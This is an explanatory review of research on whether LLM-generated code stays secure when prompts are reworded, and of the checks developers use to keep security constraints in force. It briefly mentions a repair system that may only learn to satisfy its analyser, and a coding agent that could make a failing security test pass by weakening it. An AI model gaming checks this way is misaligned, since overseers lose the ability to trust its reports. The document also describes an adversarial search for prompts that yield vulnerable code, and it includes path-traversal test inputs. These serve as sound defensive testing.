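*How Secure is Secure Code Generation?* (Tessa, Olatunji and colleagues, 2026) reports the most detailed test. Turning the comments in a prompt into informal questions lowered the share of secure programs by 3 to 11 percentage points for the two methods that train a model. The share of programs that were both secure and functional was already between 7% and 16% before the researchers changed any prompt, and they describe the 3% to 17% measured afterwards as a collapse.

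### Three methods from before 2025

SVEN, which He and Vechev (2023) introduced in *Large Language Models for Code*, adds a prefix to a model and leaves the model's own parameters unchanged. The prefix is a set of learned numbers that influences the model much as extra text before the prompt would. It has about 0.1% as many parameters as the model. One version of the prefix favours secure code and another favours vulnerable code.

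On CodeGen-2.7B, an early open model, the secure prefix raised the secure rate from 59.1% to 92.3%. The secure rate is the share of programs in which CodeQL found no weakness. A plain comment stating that the following code is secure had no such effect.

SafeCoder (2024) uses fine-tuning, which continues a model's training on selected examples. The training data combine general instructions with 465 security examples covering 23 types of weakness in six programming languages.

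*PromSec* (Nazzal, Khalil and colleagues, 2024) repairs code repeatedly without retraining the language model. GPT-3.5 Turbo writes a program, and an analyser checks it. If the analyser finds a weakness, a separate neural network repairs a graph of the code's structure, and the system turns the repaired code into an improved prompt for the next attempt. The loop ends when the analyser finds no weaknesses or the system reaches a fixed number of rounds.

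### An early claim of robustness

He and Vechev tested SVEN on the email-removal task that Pearce and colleagues had reworded in 2021. The unmodified CodeGen model's secure rate varied between versions of the prompt, but SVEN's was 100% on all of them. The researchers suggest that SVEN's learned prefix influences the model more strongly than small changes to the prompt do.

This was a single task, and it involved SQL injection, one of the nine weaknesses in SVEN's training data. CodeQL did not check whether the programs worked, but Fu, Baker and colleagues (2024) later did for a set of similar tasks in *Constrained Decoding for Secure Code Generation*. On their version of the email task, the share of programs that were both secure and correct was 74 percentage points lower with SVEN than without it.

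Code written for another of their tasks can be vulnerable to cross-site scripting, in which a web page runs an attacker's script. All of SVEN's programs passed CodeQL's security check, as did 22.8% of CodeGen's. But only 4% of SVEN's programs were both secure and correct, compared with 18% of CodeGen's.

### Comments recast as questions

For SVEN and SafeCoder, each prompt is an unfinished program with comments that describe what comes next. Tessa and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite the comments as a novice's questions. In other versions, they kept only one comment, either as written or turned into a short question. The table shows the secure rate according to CodeQL.

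| Model | Original comments | Informal questions | One comment left | One comment left, as a question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVEN, CodeGen-350M | 87.8% | 76.5% | 83.2% | 86.3% |
| SVEN, CodeGen-2B | 93.7% | 84.8% | 93.0% | 91.6% |
| SVEN, CodeGen-6B | 88.6% | 77.5% | 88.7% | 90.5% |
| SafeCoder, CodeLlama-7B | 89.0% | 86.3% | 86.8% | 86.4% |

Informal questions did the most harm to SVEN, possibly because CodeGen only continues a text and may follow a novice's question with something other than finished code. Removing comments usually did less harm. The largest CodeGen model withstood rewording no better than the smallest. The researchers also reversed security comments, for instance from "validate inputs" to "disable input validation". Scores fell, but this edit changes the meaning of the prompt, so the drop is not evidence about rewording.

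With the prefix that favours vulnerable code, the same rewordings mostly made the programs safer. On CodeGen-2B, the gap between the secure rates under the two prefixes fell from 58.5 points with the original comments to 46.4 points with informal questions. The rewording seems to have weakened the influence of both prefixes.

The comparison does not include results for unmodified CodeGen models on the reworded prompts, so it can't show how much of the drop is specific to SVEN. Wang, Zhong and colleagues found that meaning-preserving paraphrases barely changed the average vulnerability rate of ordinary models.

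However, some of the informal questions changed more than the wording. *Position* (2026), a follow-up paper by the same researchers, includes one pair of prompts. The original comment is a request for a command that gets a user's information. The informal version is a question about how to use Python's `subprocess` module to run a shell command, which suggests a riskier design because it invites command injection. The paper describes SafeCoder's drop from 89.0% to 86.3% as "minor sensitivity rather than severe brittleness", which is a fair reading.

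PromSec's secure rate, as measured by the analyser Bandit, rose from 88% with the original comments to 90% with informal ones and 98% after the researchers added 200 lines of unused code. Tessa and colleagues suggest that difficult inputs trigger more rounds of repair. They also warn that the system may simply learn to satisfy the analyser.

### What lies behind the reported collapse

The researchers then tested all three methods on CodeSecEval, a set of Python tasks whose unit tests check both function and security. A program now counted as secure and functional only if it passed the unit tests and CodeQL, Bandit and GPT-4o all found no weakness in it. In the table, each arrow goes from the result with the original wording to the result with informal questions.

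| Method | Secure rate on the earlier tasks | Secure-and-functional rate | Passed the unit tests | Produced any code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVEN | 88–94% | 7.0% → 3.4% | 5.8% → 2.1% | 79.4% → 55.5% |
| SafeCoder | 89% | 10.2% → 4.3% | 3.0% → 1.3% | 73.4% → 45.7% |
| PromSec | 88% | 15.5% → 15.2% | 13.3% → 4.8% | 100% → 100% |

Most of the drop comes from changes in the tasks and the measure. SafeCoder fell from 89.0% to 4.3%, but 78.8 of those 84.7 points were lost before any rewording. PromSec scored 17.6%, the top of the reported range, with reversed comments and 15.5% with the original ones.

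The secure-and-functional rates also contradict the unit-test results. A program had to pass the tests to count as secure and functional, so the joint rate can't be higher than the share that passed. Yet SafeCoder's joint rate is 10.2%, and only 3.0% of its programs passed. The joint rates for SVEN and SafeCoder match GPT-4o's verdicts almost exactly, which suggests that the published figures leave out the unit tests.

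The unit-test results are therefore the better guide. PromSec's joint rate barely changed, but the share of its programs that passed the tests fell from 13.3% to 4.8%. By this measure, informal questions cut the success rate of all three methods, which was already very low, by more than half.

Part of that fall occurred because SVEN and SafeCoder often returned nothing when the comment was a question, which the researchers counted as a failure. Among the programs the models did produce, the share that passed the tests also fell, from 7.3% to 3.8% for SVEN and from 4.1% to 2.8% for SafeCoder.

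Details lost in rewording may explain some of the rest. In one published task, a function reads a login token from a request header called `AuthToken`. The informal version of the prompt omits the header's name, and SVEN's program looked for a different header.

The tests for this task are also hard to pass by following the prompt. The original prompt specifies loading the token with `cPickle`, a Python module for restoring stored objects, but the tests supply a token in a format `cPickle` cannot read. They also require the function to return a particular sentence for a tampered token, which the prompt does not include. If other tasks have similar problems, the low rates are partly due to the benchmark.

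SVEN and SafeCoder each attempted 67 tasks ten times, so SVEN's rates correspond to only about 39 and 14 successful programs out of 670. A few tasks could account for the whole difference. Both methods also choose tokens partly at random, so a different random seed could give different programs. Tessa and colleagues ran each experiment once and argue that the two methods always give identical results, but fixing the seed only makes the results for that seed repeatable.

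### How far static analysers overstate security

When the CodeSecEval prompts kept their original wording, CodeQL reported no weakness in 66.3% of SVEN's expected programs, 64.8% of SafeCoder's and 98.5% of PromSec's. Tessa and colleagues compare these rates with the unit test results and conclude that static analysers overestimate security by 7 to 21 times.

That ratio mixes two problems, because an analyser can correctly find no known weakness in a broken program. Sixty percent of PromSec's programs did not run correctly. One task required a function called `create_private_key`, and PromSec returned a script that generates and prints a key but never defines the function. The researchers suggest that repeatedly rewriting a prompt to improve security can remove other requirements, much as automatic compression can.

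In *Understanding and Improving Model Editing for Secure Code Generation*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) inspected 40 generated programs by hand to check CodeQL's accuracy. CodeQL was right about 37, raised one false alarm and missed two real flaws. The researchers used rules matched to the weakness in each task, so CodeQL may do worse on unfamiliar code.

The more recent *Beyond Passing Tests* (Kadam, 2026) tested 66 techniques for improving code generated by Google's Gemma 4 31B. The security techniques reduced the number of analyser reports far more often than they raised the share of programs that were both functional and secure, which suggests that fewer reports still do not reliably mean better programs.

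Kadam also compared the techniques with simply generating several programs and keeping the one that ranks best. Only one of the 66 techniques clearly beat this on its own main goal, about as many as chance would produce.

### Editing a model's parameters

Sun and colleagues studied model editing, which changes a small part of a model's parameters directly. They applied three editing methods to six open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, using 710 pairs of vulnerable and repaired functions. They compared these methods with CoSec, in which a second, usually smaller model steers token choice during generation.

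To test robustness, they altered the email-removal task that He and Vechev used. The table gives the secure rates averaged over all six models and three temperatures.

| Method | Standard tasks | Altered versions of the email task |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 70.6% | 88.6% |
| DINM (editing) | 78.1% | 95.2% |
| UltraEdit (editing) | 75.0% | 92.7% |
| DEFER, adapted (editing) | 70.2% | 85.3% |
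| CoSec | 71.2% | 81.2% |

DINM and UltraEdit still outperformed the original models on the altered prompts, while CoSec did worse than no protection. This is encouraging for model editing, but the original models were already secure about 89% of the time, which left little room for improvement. The prompt changes also included switching to a different database library and moving settings out of the code, and the effect of reworded comments was not reported separately.

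DINM, the safest method, also reduced the models' coding performance the most. At the lowest temperature, it lowered the average share of HumanEval problems they solved from 45.4% to 37.0%. Sun and colleagues therefore developed SafeEdit, which retrains an edited model on ordinary programming tasks while keeping the edited parameters close to their new values. Across eight models, SafeEdit raised the share of programs that were both secure and correct from 44.3% to 50.3%. Sun and colleagues did not include it in the test with altered prompts.

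### Training a model to consider security unprompted

In *SecPI*, Wang, Mündler and colleagues (2026) try more directly to make security independent of the prompt. They gave a reasoning model programming tasks with detailed instructions to consider possible weaknesses. They then trained other models on the resulting reasoning and code, but removed the security instructions from the prompts. The trained models learned to think about security without being asked.

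This training raised QwQ 32B's secure-and-functional rate on CWEval from 48.2% to 62.2% with prompts that never mention security, so it should help when someone deletes a general request for secure code. After training on injection flaws alone, the model also wrote safer code for tasks with memory risks. However, these results use each benchmark's standard descriptions, so they do not show whether the gain persists when the task is paraphrased.

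### Searching for prompts that fail

Einstein, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SecureForge*, leave the model unchanged and improve its system prompt, which stays the same however a user words a request. The method has three stages:

1. A language model writes ordinary programming tasks based on known weaknesses, without mentioning any attack. The researchers keep the tasks for which the tested model writes code that the static analyser Semgrep flags.
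2. A language model repeatedly turns each task into a related one. If the old task produces flagged code with probability *p* and the new one with probability *q*, the search moves to the new task with probability *q*/*p*, or always if *q* is larger. This favours tasks that often fail while still exploring new ones.
3. Another program tries out changes to the system prompt, guided by Semgrep's reports, and keeps those that reduce the number of failures.

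The study covered several models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6. On 250 new tasks, the leading models wrote flagged code 23% of the time on average, even when the prompt asked for security and named the relevant weaknesses. The tasks came from a search for failures, so this is not the rate for everyday requests. The improved system prompts reduced the rate of flagged code by up to 48%, with little change in how often the code passed its functional tests. They also helped on 203 tasks from real sessions with coding agents.

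This shows that the protection carries over to new tasks, but not that it withstands rewording. The second-stage instructions ask for a task that is "meaningfully different" but needs the same skills, so the experiment doesn't test whether the code stays secure when the same request is worded differently. Semgrep was also used both to guide the improvements and to evaluate the results, so some of the gain may come from avoiding code that Semgrep flags.

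The improvement covered almost every type of weakness. One of the two exceptions was missing authentication, which is the weakness the invoice endpoint has when someone deletes "signed-in" from the prompt. Einstein and colleagues suggest that authentication depends on design decisions beyond a single file.

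## How can a developer keep a constraint in force when the prompt changes?

A developer can most reliably keep a constraint in force by writing it down outside the prompt and testing the generated code against it. A test that requests another customer's invoice works the same way whatever the prompt says. Checks on the prompt take less effort and can catch a dropped phrase before the model writes any code, but researchers have hardly tested them. Neither kind of check covers a constraint that nobody has written down.

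### Listing the constraints before an edit

People sometimes delete a phrase because they don't know why it is there. *A Taxonomy of Prompt Defects in LLM Systems* (2025) describes new team members who remove odd-looking phrases and so bring back the defects those phrases prevented. It recommends documenting prompts, including any workarounds, as carefully as code.

For security, that documentation can be a list of constraints, each with the words in the prompt that express it. After an edit, the developer uses the list to check that every constraint is still in the prompt. Cicalese and colleagues also advise checking that phrases expressing constraints remain after an edit, but they did not test this advice.

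A language model can draft the list. In their study of compaction, Salle and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 extract the constraints from coding sessions. They told it to split compound instructions into single constraints, quote the user's exact words for each one, and ignore rules that only the agent had stated. Software can search the edited prompt for such quotations, and a person needs to check only the ones it can't find. If a paraphrase dropped "signed-in", for instance, the person would confirm that "customers who have logged in" means the same.

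Salle and colleagues also told the model not to list the main task as a constraint. In the invoice prompt, "signed-in" and "their own" are part of the task description, so a model given this instruction might leave them out, and a person should check the draft. *IF-RewardBench* (2026), a benchmark for models that judge whether answers follow instructions, treats a checklist as incorrect if it omits a mandatory constraint or contains vague, outdated, invented or wrongly paraphrased ones. An omission is probably the most dangerous fault in a security list, because nobody will later check for the missing constraint.

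The list should be complete, but models can follow requirements less reliably when the prompt includes all of them. Yang and colleagues found that models met a requirement 98.7% of the time when it was the only one in the prompt. With 19 requirements, the average fell to 85.0% for GPT-4o and 79.7% for Llama 3.3 70B. A few of the requirements conflicted, but the models also failed to meet some that had no obvious conflict.

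Yang and colleagues therefore had software search for the best subset of requirements to state. On average, the selected subsets improved compliance by 3.8% and shortened the prompts by more than 40%, partly by leaving out things the model did anyway. This is a risky way to shorten a prompt that contains security constraints, because models are more likely to stop meeting unstated requirements after an update. The researchers recommend testing every requirement, stated or not, for each new prompt or model.

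### Software that checks prompts

Cicalese and colleagues propose a linter for prompts but have not built it. Programmers already use linters to flag suspicious code without running it. The proposed linter would warn if a type of phrase was missing, or if a sensitive phrase was weakened or in a position where the model might give it little attention.

A tool can't identify missing requirements from grammar alone, but it could find them more easily by comparing the old and new prompts. It could then show the developer each deleted phrase and have them confirm whether it contained a constraint.

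Existing prompt checkers look for problems other than missing security constraints. *When Prompt Engineering Meets Software Engineering* (2025) introduces CNL-P, a structured language for prompts, and a linter that finds errors like those a compiler finds in code. The linter was right in all 47 test cases, and GPT-4o in 76.6% of them. But a prompt can follow the rules of CNL-P and still omit who may download an invoice. A structured format would help more if it had a mandatory field for access rules, because software can easily detect an empty field.

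A checker can also mistake protective text for a problem. *Configuration, Not Conscience* (2026) reports the results of running PromptLint, a rule-based checker, on 407 system prompts. Prompts for app-building tools had the lowest average security score, partly because they contain defensive language and quoted attacks. A developer trying to raise the score might delete the sentences that protect the code. Neither study tested whether a checker notices the loss of a security constraint.

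### Supplying the requirements separately

Software can also store security requirements outside the prompt and supply them whenever a model writes code, much as pinning reinserts a rule after compaction. Farinha (2026), in *Applying Security by Design at the Point of Execution*, tested this with requirements from a security manual he wrote. A tool matched terms in each task to groups of requirements, and the coding agent received the matching requirements before it started.

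On 59 Python tasks, the share of programs that passed every security test rose from 44.1% to 78.0%, as judged by a language model. The programs passed 30 of 34 path-traversal tests, up from 16. But the share that passed every functional test fell from 42.4% to 33.9%. The share that was both secure and functional rose from 20.3% to 30.5%, but that increase could be due to chance.

Farinha also used 28 tasks from *BaxBench*, which attacks the running application. Among the working programs, the share with no successful attack rose from 65% to 86%. But the number of working programs fell from 26 to 21, so the number that were both working and secure rose only from 17 to 18. Some programs failed because they were stricter than the tests allowed. One required passwords of at least eight characters, but the test used "pass1".

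This method removes the need for a general request for security in the prompt. But the tool selects requirements based on the task text, so trimming the prompt can change which ones it selects. A general manual also doesn't contain the rules of a particular application.

In *The Effect of Security-Focused Prompts on Reported Findings*, Andročec recommends fitting security requirements to the application's trust model, which describes who and what the application can trust. He also recommends naming both the libraries to use and the protections they should provide.

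### Asking the model to check its own work

Models can find flaws in their own code, but Morkonda and colleagues note that models don't usually check it before returning it. Wang and colleagues tested two ways of making a model think more about its code. In chain-of-thought prompting, the model works through the task in steps. In self-correction, it writes the code, then reviews it in the role of a security expert and returns an improved version.

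The table shows vulnerability rates for complete prompts (L0) and vague, sometimes contradictory ones (L3). The all-task figures are averages weighted by the number of tasks in each category.

| Tasks | Prompt | No extra step | Chain-of-thought | Self-correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | L0 | 20.1% | 17.6% | 16.2% |
| All | L3 | 35.3% | 30.0% | 27.9% |
| Access control | L0 | 13.59% | 13.41% | 14.64% |
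| Access control | L3 | 49.84% | 43.41% | 42.41% |
| Neutralising input | L0 | 31.25% | 18.61% | 14.59% |
| Neutralising input | L3 | 30.75% | 25.57% | 19.79% |
| Exception handling | L0 | 23.12% | 27.49% | 28.57% |
| Exception handling | L3 | 58.59% | 49.79% | 49.44% |

Both methods helped overall, but neither made up for a vague prompt. Complete prompts with no extra step led to fewer vulnerable programs than vague prompts with self-correction.

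The most useful result is that self-correction helped more with input handling than with access control. With complete prompts, it cut the rate for input handling by more than half. For access control, it closed only about a fifth of the gap between vague and complete prompts. This is probably because the model can already separate a user's text from a database command, but it can't work out who may rename a document unless the prompt specifies it.

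Chain-of-thought did better with the L2 prompts, which, like the trimmed invoice prompt, state the goal but omit critical details. It lowered the rate of access-control flaws from 27.81% to 20.91%, about halfway to the rate for complete prompts. Self-correction lowered it to 23.95%.

Some rates rose, including those for exception handling with complete prompts. Wang and colleagues conclude that the two methods are effective at reducing the risk. That conclusion is fair for input handling but too optimistic for access control. A reviewing model might do better if it also received the list of constraints, but the experiment did not test this.

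### Testing several programs

A single secure program doesn't show that a prompt reliably produces secure code. If a prompt leads to a missing safeguard with probability *p*, the chance that at least one of *n* independently generated programs lacks it is

P(at least one failure) = 1 − (1 − p)^n

If each program has a probability *p* = 0.1 of showing the failure, a developer needs 29 programs to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. For *p* = 0.01, the developer needs 299.

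These numbers assume that the test detects every failure. A test that detects only half of them effectively halves *p*, so the developer would need 59 programs instead of 29. A clean result doesn't prove that the prompt is safe. If the prompt produces programs without the safeguard 2% of the time, all 29 programs will still contain it in about 56% of trials.

Testing several phrasings of a prompt helps a developer find missing safeguards when the wording affects the result. Suppose one in ten paraphrases always leads to a missing safeguard and the others never do. A developer who picks one paraphrase at random and generates 29 programs from it has a 10% chance of finding the problem. Generating one program from each of 29 randomly chosen paraphrases raises the chance to about 95%. With five paraphrases, the chance is 41% however many programs the developer generates from each.

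The paraphrases have to keep every constraint. If the developer paraphrases the trimmed invoice prompt, every version will lack the ownership rule, and the results will show only how often the model adds the rule without being asked.

Einstein and colleagues provide a toolkit that automates part of this work. One command can create five tasks for each chosen weakness, generate ten programs for each task and scan the results with Semgrep or CodeQL. The tasks are different requests, not paraphrases of one prompt. A general scan would not detect a missing ownership check, so the developer needs a separate test for that.

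### Security tests for the invoice endpoint

The invoice constraints can be written as requests that the server should refuse. In this constructed example, `stranger` is a visitor who has not signed in, and `anna` is a signed-in customer. `anna-1.pdf` belongs to Anna, and `ben-1.pdf` belongs to another customer, Ben.

```python
def test_stranger_is_refused(stranger):
    reply = stranger.get("/invoice?name=anna-1.pdf")
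    assert reply.status_code in (302, 401, 403)

def test_other_customers_invoice_is_refused(anna):
    reply = anna.get("/invoice?name=ben-1.pdf")
    assert reply.status_code in (403, 404)

def test_file_outside_folder_is_refused(anna):
    reply = anna.get("/invoice?name=../secret.txt")
    assert reply.status_code in (400, 403, 404)
```

The numbers are standard web response codes. A 302 redirects the visitor, in this case to the login page, and the others indicate refusals or errors. A successful download would return 200, so the test would fail.

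For the last test, the file `secret.txt` must exist just outside the invoices folder, so that an insecure program has something to reveal. The test database must also list `../secret.txt` as one of Anna's invoices. Otherwise, the ownership check would reject the request before the program reached the path check, and the test would pass even if the path check were missing.

The table compares the code from the full prompt, the code from the short prompt, and a third program that has a login check and uses Flask's `send_from_directory` but does not check ownership.

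| Test | Full prompt | Short prompt | Login check and `send_from_directory` |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna downloads her own invoice | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| A stranger is refused | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| Ben's invoice is refused | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| A file outside the folder is refused | Pass | Fail | Pass |

The ordinary download test cannot tell the three programs apart, but it would catch an endpoint that refuses every request.

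These tests cover only the attacks they include. To catch a path check that wrongly accepts a neighbouring folder, as in the archive example, the developer would have to add a test that requests a file from that folder.

The tests should also come from the constraint list, not from the current prompt. An agent that writes both the code and the tests from the short prompt has no instruction to test whether Anna can download Ben's invoice.

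### Running the tests after every change

A test protects the code only if someone runs it. Services such as GitHub can keep a change out of a project's main version until chosen tests pass. The team should also require a person to approve changes to the security tests, because an agent could otherwise make a failing test pass by weakening it.

*Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends running a fixed set of tests automatically whenever the prompt template or the model changes. The tests check for broken constraints rather than identical text, which suits generated code because two programs can look very different and both be secure.

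A new model is a good reason to repeat the tests even if the prompt stays the same. In *Discrete prompt optimization using genetic algorithm for secure Python code generation*, Tony, Pintor and colleagues used software to search for prompts that led to safer code from five models. The resulting prompts tended to work best on the model they were optimised for.

*From Prompting to Engineering* (2026) points out that a regression, or loss of earlier behaviour, is hard to define when a model's output varies from run to run. One failed security test is enough to reject a single program before it enters a project. To judge an edit to a prompt template that many people reuse, however, the team has to compare failure rates before and after the edit, which requires many more programs.

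Software can generate some of the tests. *Testora* (2025) describes a tool that creates tests for changed code, runs them on the old and new versions, and uses the written description of the change to judge whether each difference is intentional. It found 19 real problems, using about 12 minutes of computing and $0.003 per change. Such a tool might detect a change that lets strangers download invoices, but only if one of its tests attempts the download and the old version refused it.

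The automatic checks can include a static analyser, although it may pass broken code. Andročec also recommends checking dependencies at this stage, because agents may add several libraries without pointing them out to the developer.

### Safe library defaults

A library can enforce a constraint even if the prompt and the generated code both omit it. Python's `tarfile` module, which unpacked the malicious archive described earlier, now does this. Python's developers added extraction filters to it in 2023, following a design document called PEP 706. The `data` filter blocks files that would land outside the chosen folder, links that point outside it, and special device files.

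Python 3.12 and 3.13 only warn programmers who don't choose a filter, but Python 3.14 applies the `data` filter by default. So the program that lost its path check after a typo would reject the malicious archive on Python 3.14, with no change to its code. On earlier versions that support filters, the programmer has to write `tar.extractall(folder, filter="data")`.

In June 2025, Python's developers fixed several flaws in the filter. One of them, CVE-2025-4517, let a malicious archive write outside the chosen folder even when code used the `data` filter. The attack used paths so long that Python stopped following the links in them and miscalculated where a file would be written. The filter also doesn't stop an archive from filling the disk, and generated code can switch it off by choosing `fully_trusted`.

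A team can set its own safe defaults. In Flask, for example, a function that runs before every request can require a login for all URLs except those on a public list. The program written from the short prompt would then reject anyone who isn't logged in. But logged-in customers could still download each other's invoices, because the program reads files from the folder without checking who owns them.

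### Machine-checked proofs

A proof can cover every input that meets its assumptions, while a test covers only the inputs it tries. Such proofs used to take experts years, but AI has greatly reduced the work involved. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026) reports that the libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project, and that the proofs run to 180 million lines.

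The work started from existing fuzz tests, which feed a program large numbers of generated inputs to find crashes. According to RBC-Ukraine's *Скрытые ошибки в ПО*, a Russian-language news report, Claude turned these tests into mathematical specifications. It then proved that 239 entry points, the places where the tests call the libraries, would not crash under the stated conditions. A separate program, Rocq, checked the proofs. When Claude found a bug, it could repair the code and prove the new version safe. One bug in an image decoder appeared only with about 64 MB of input and more than 2 GB of memory, so ordinary tests could easily miss it.

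Kleppmann (2025) explains in *Prediction* that nobody has to trust the model that wrote a proof, because a small, verified program checks the proof and rejects it if it is invalid. A mistake only makes the model try again. But the guarantee covers only the stated property, inputs and assumptions. For example, the Anthropic proofs apply to single-threaded programs for RISC-V processors in a simplified model of Linux.

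Someone also has to specify what the program should do, as Metz, in *Cyber Defence*, notes. "The program does not crash" applies to almost any software. The invoice endpoint needs a specification of its own, such as:

> The server sends a file only if the request comes from a signed-in user, the file belongs to that user, and the file is inside the invoices folder.

A small edit can weaken this sentence just as it can weaken a prompt. If someone deletes "the file belongs to that user", the secure program still meets the specification, but so does a program that sends Ben's invoice to Anna, and the proof checker would accept a valid proof for either. Deleting the test that requests Ben's invoice would have a similar effect, because the insecure program would pass the remaining tests. Any change to a specification or a security test therefore needs a reviewer who knows which constraints that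 specification or test is supposed to enforce.
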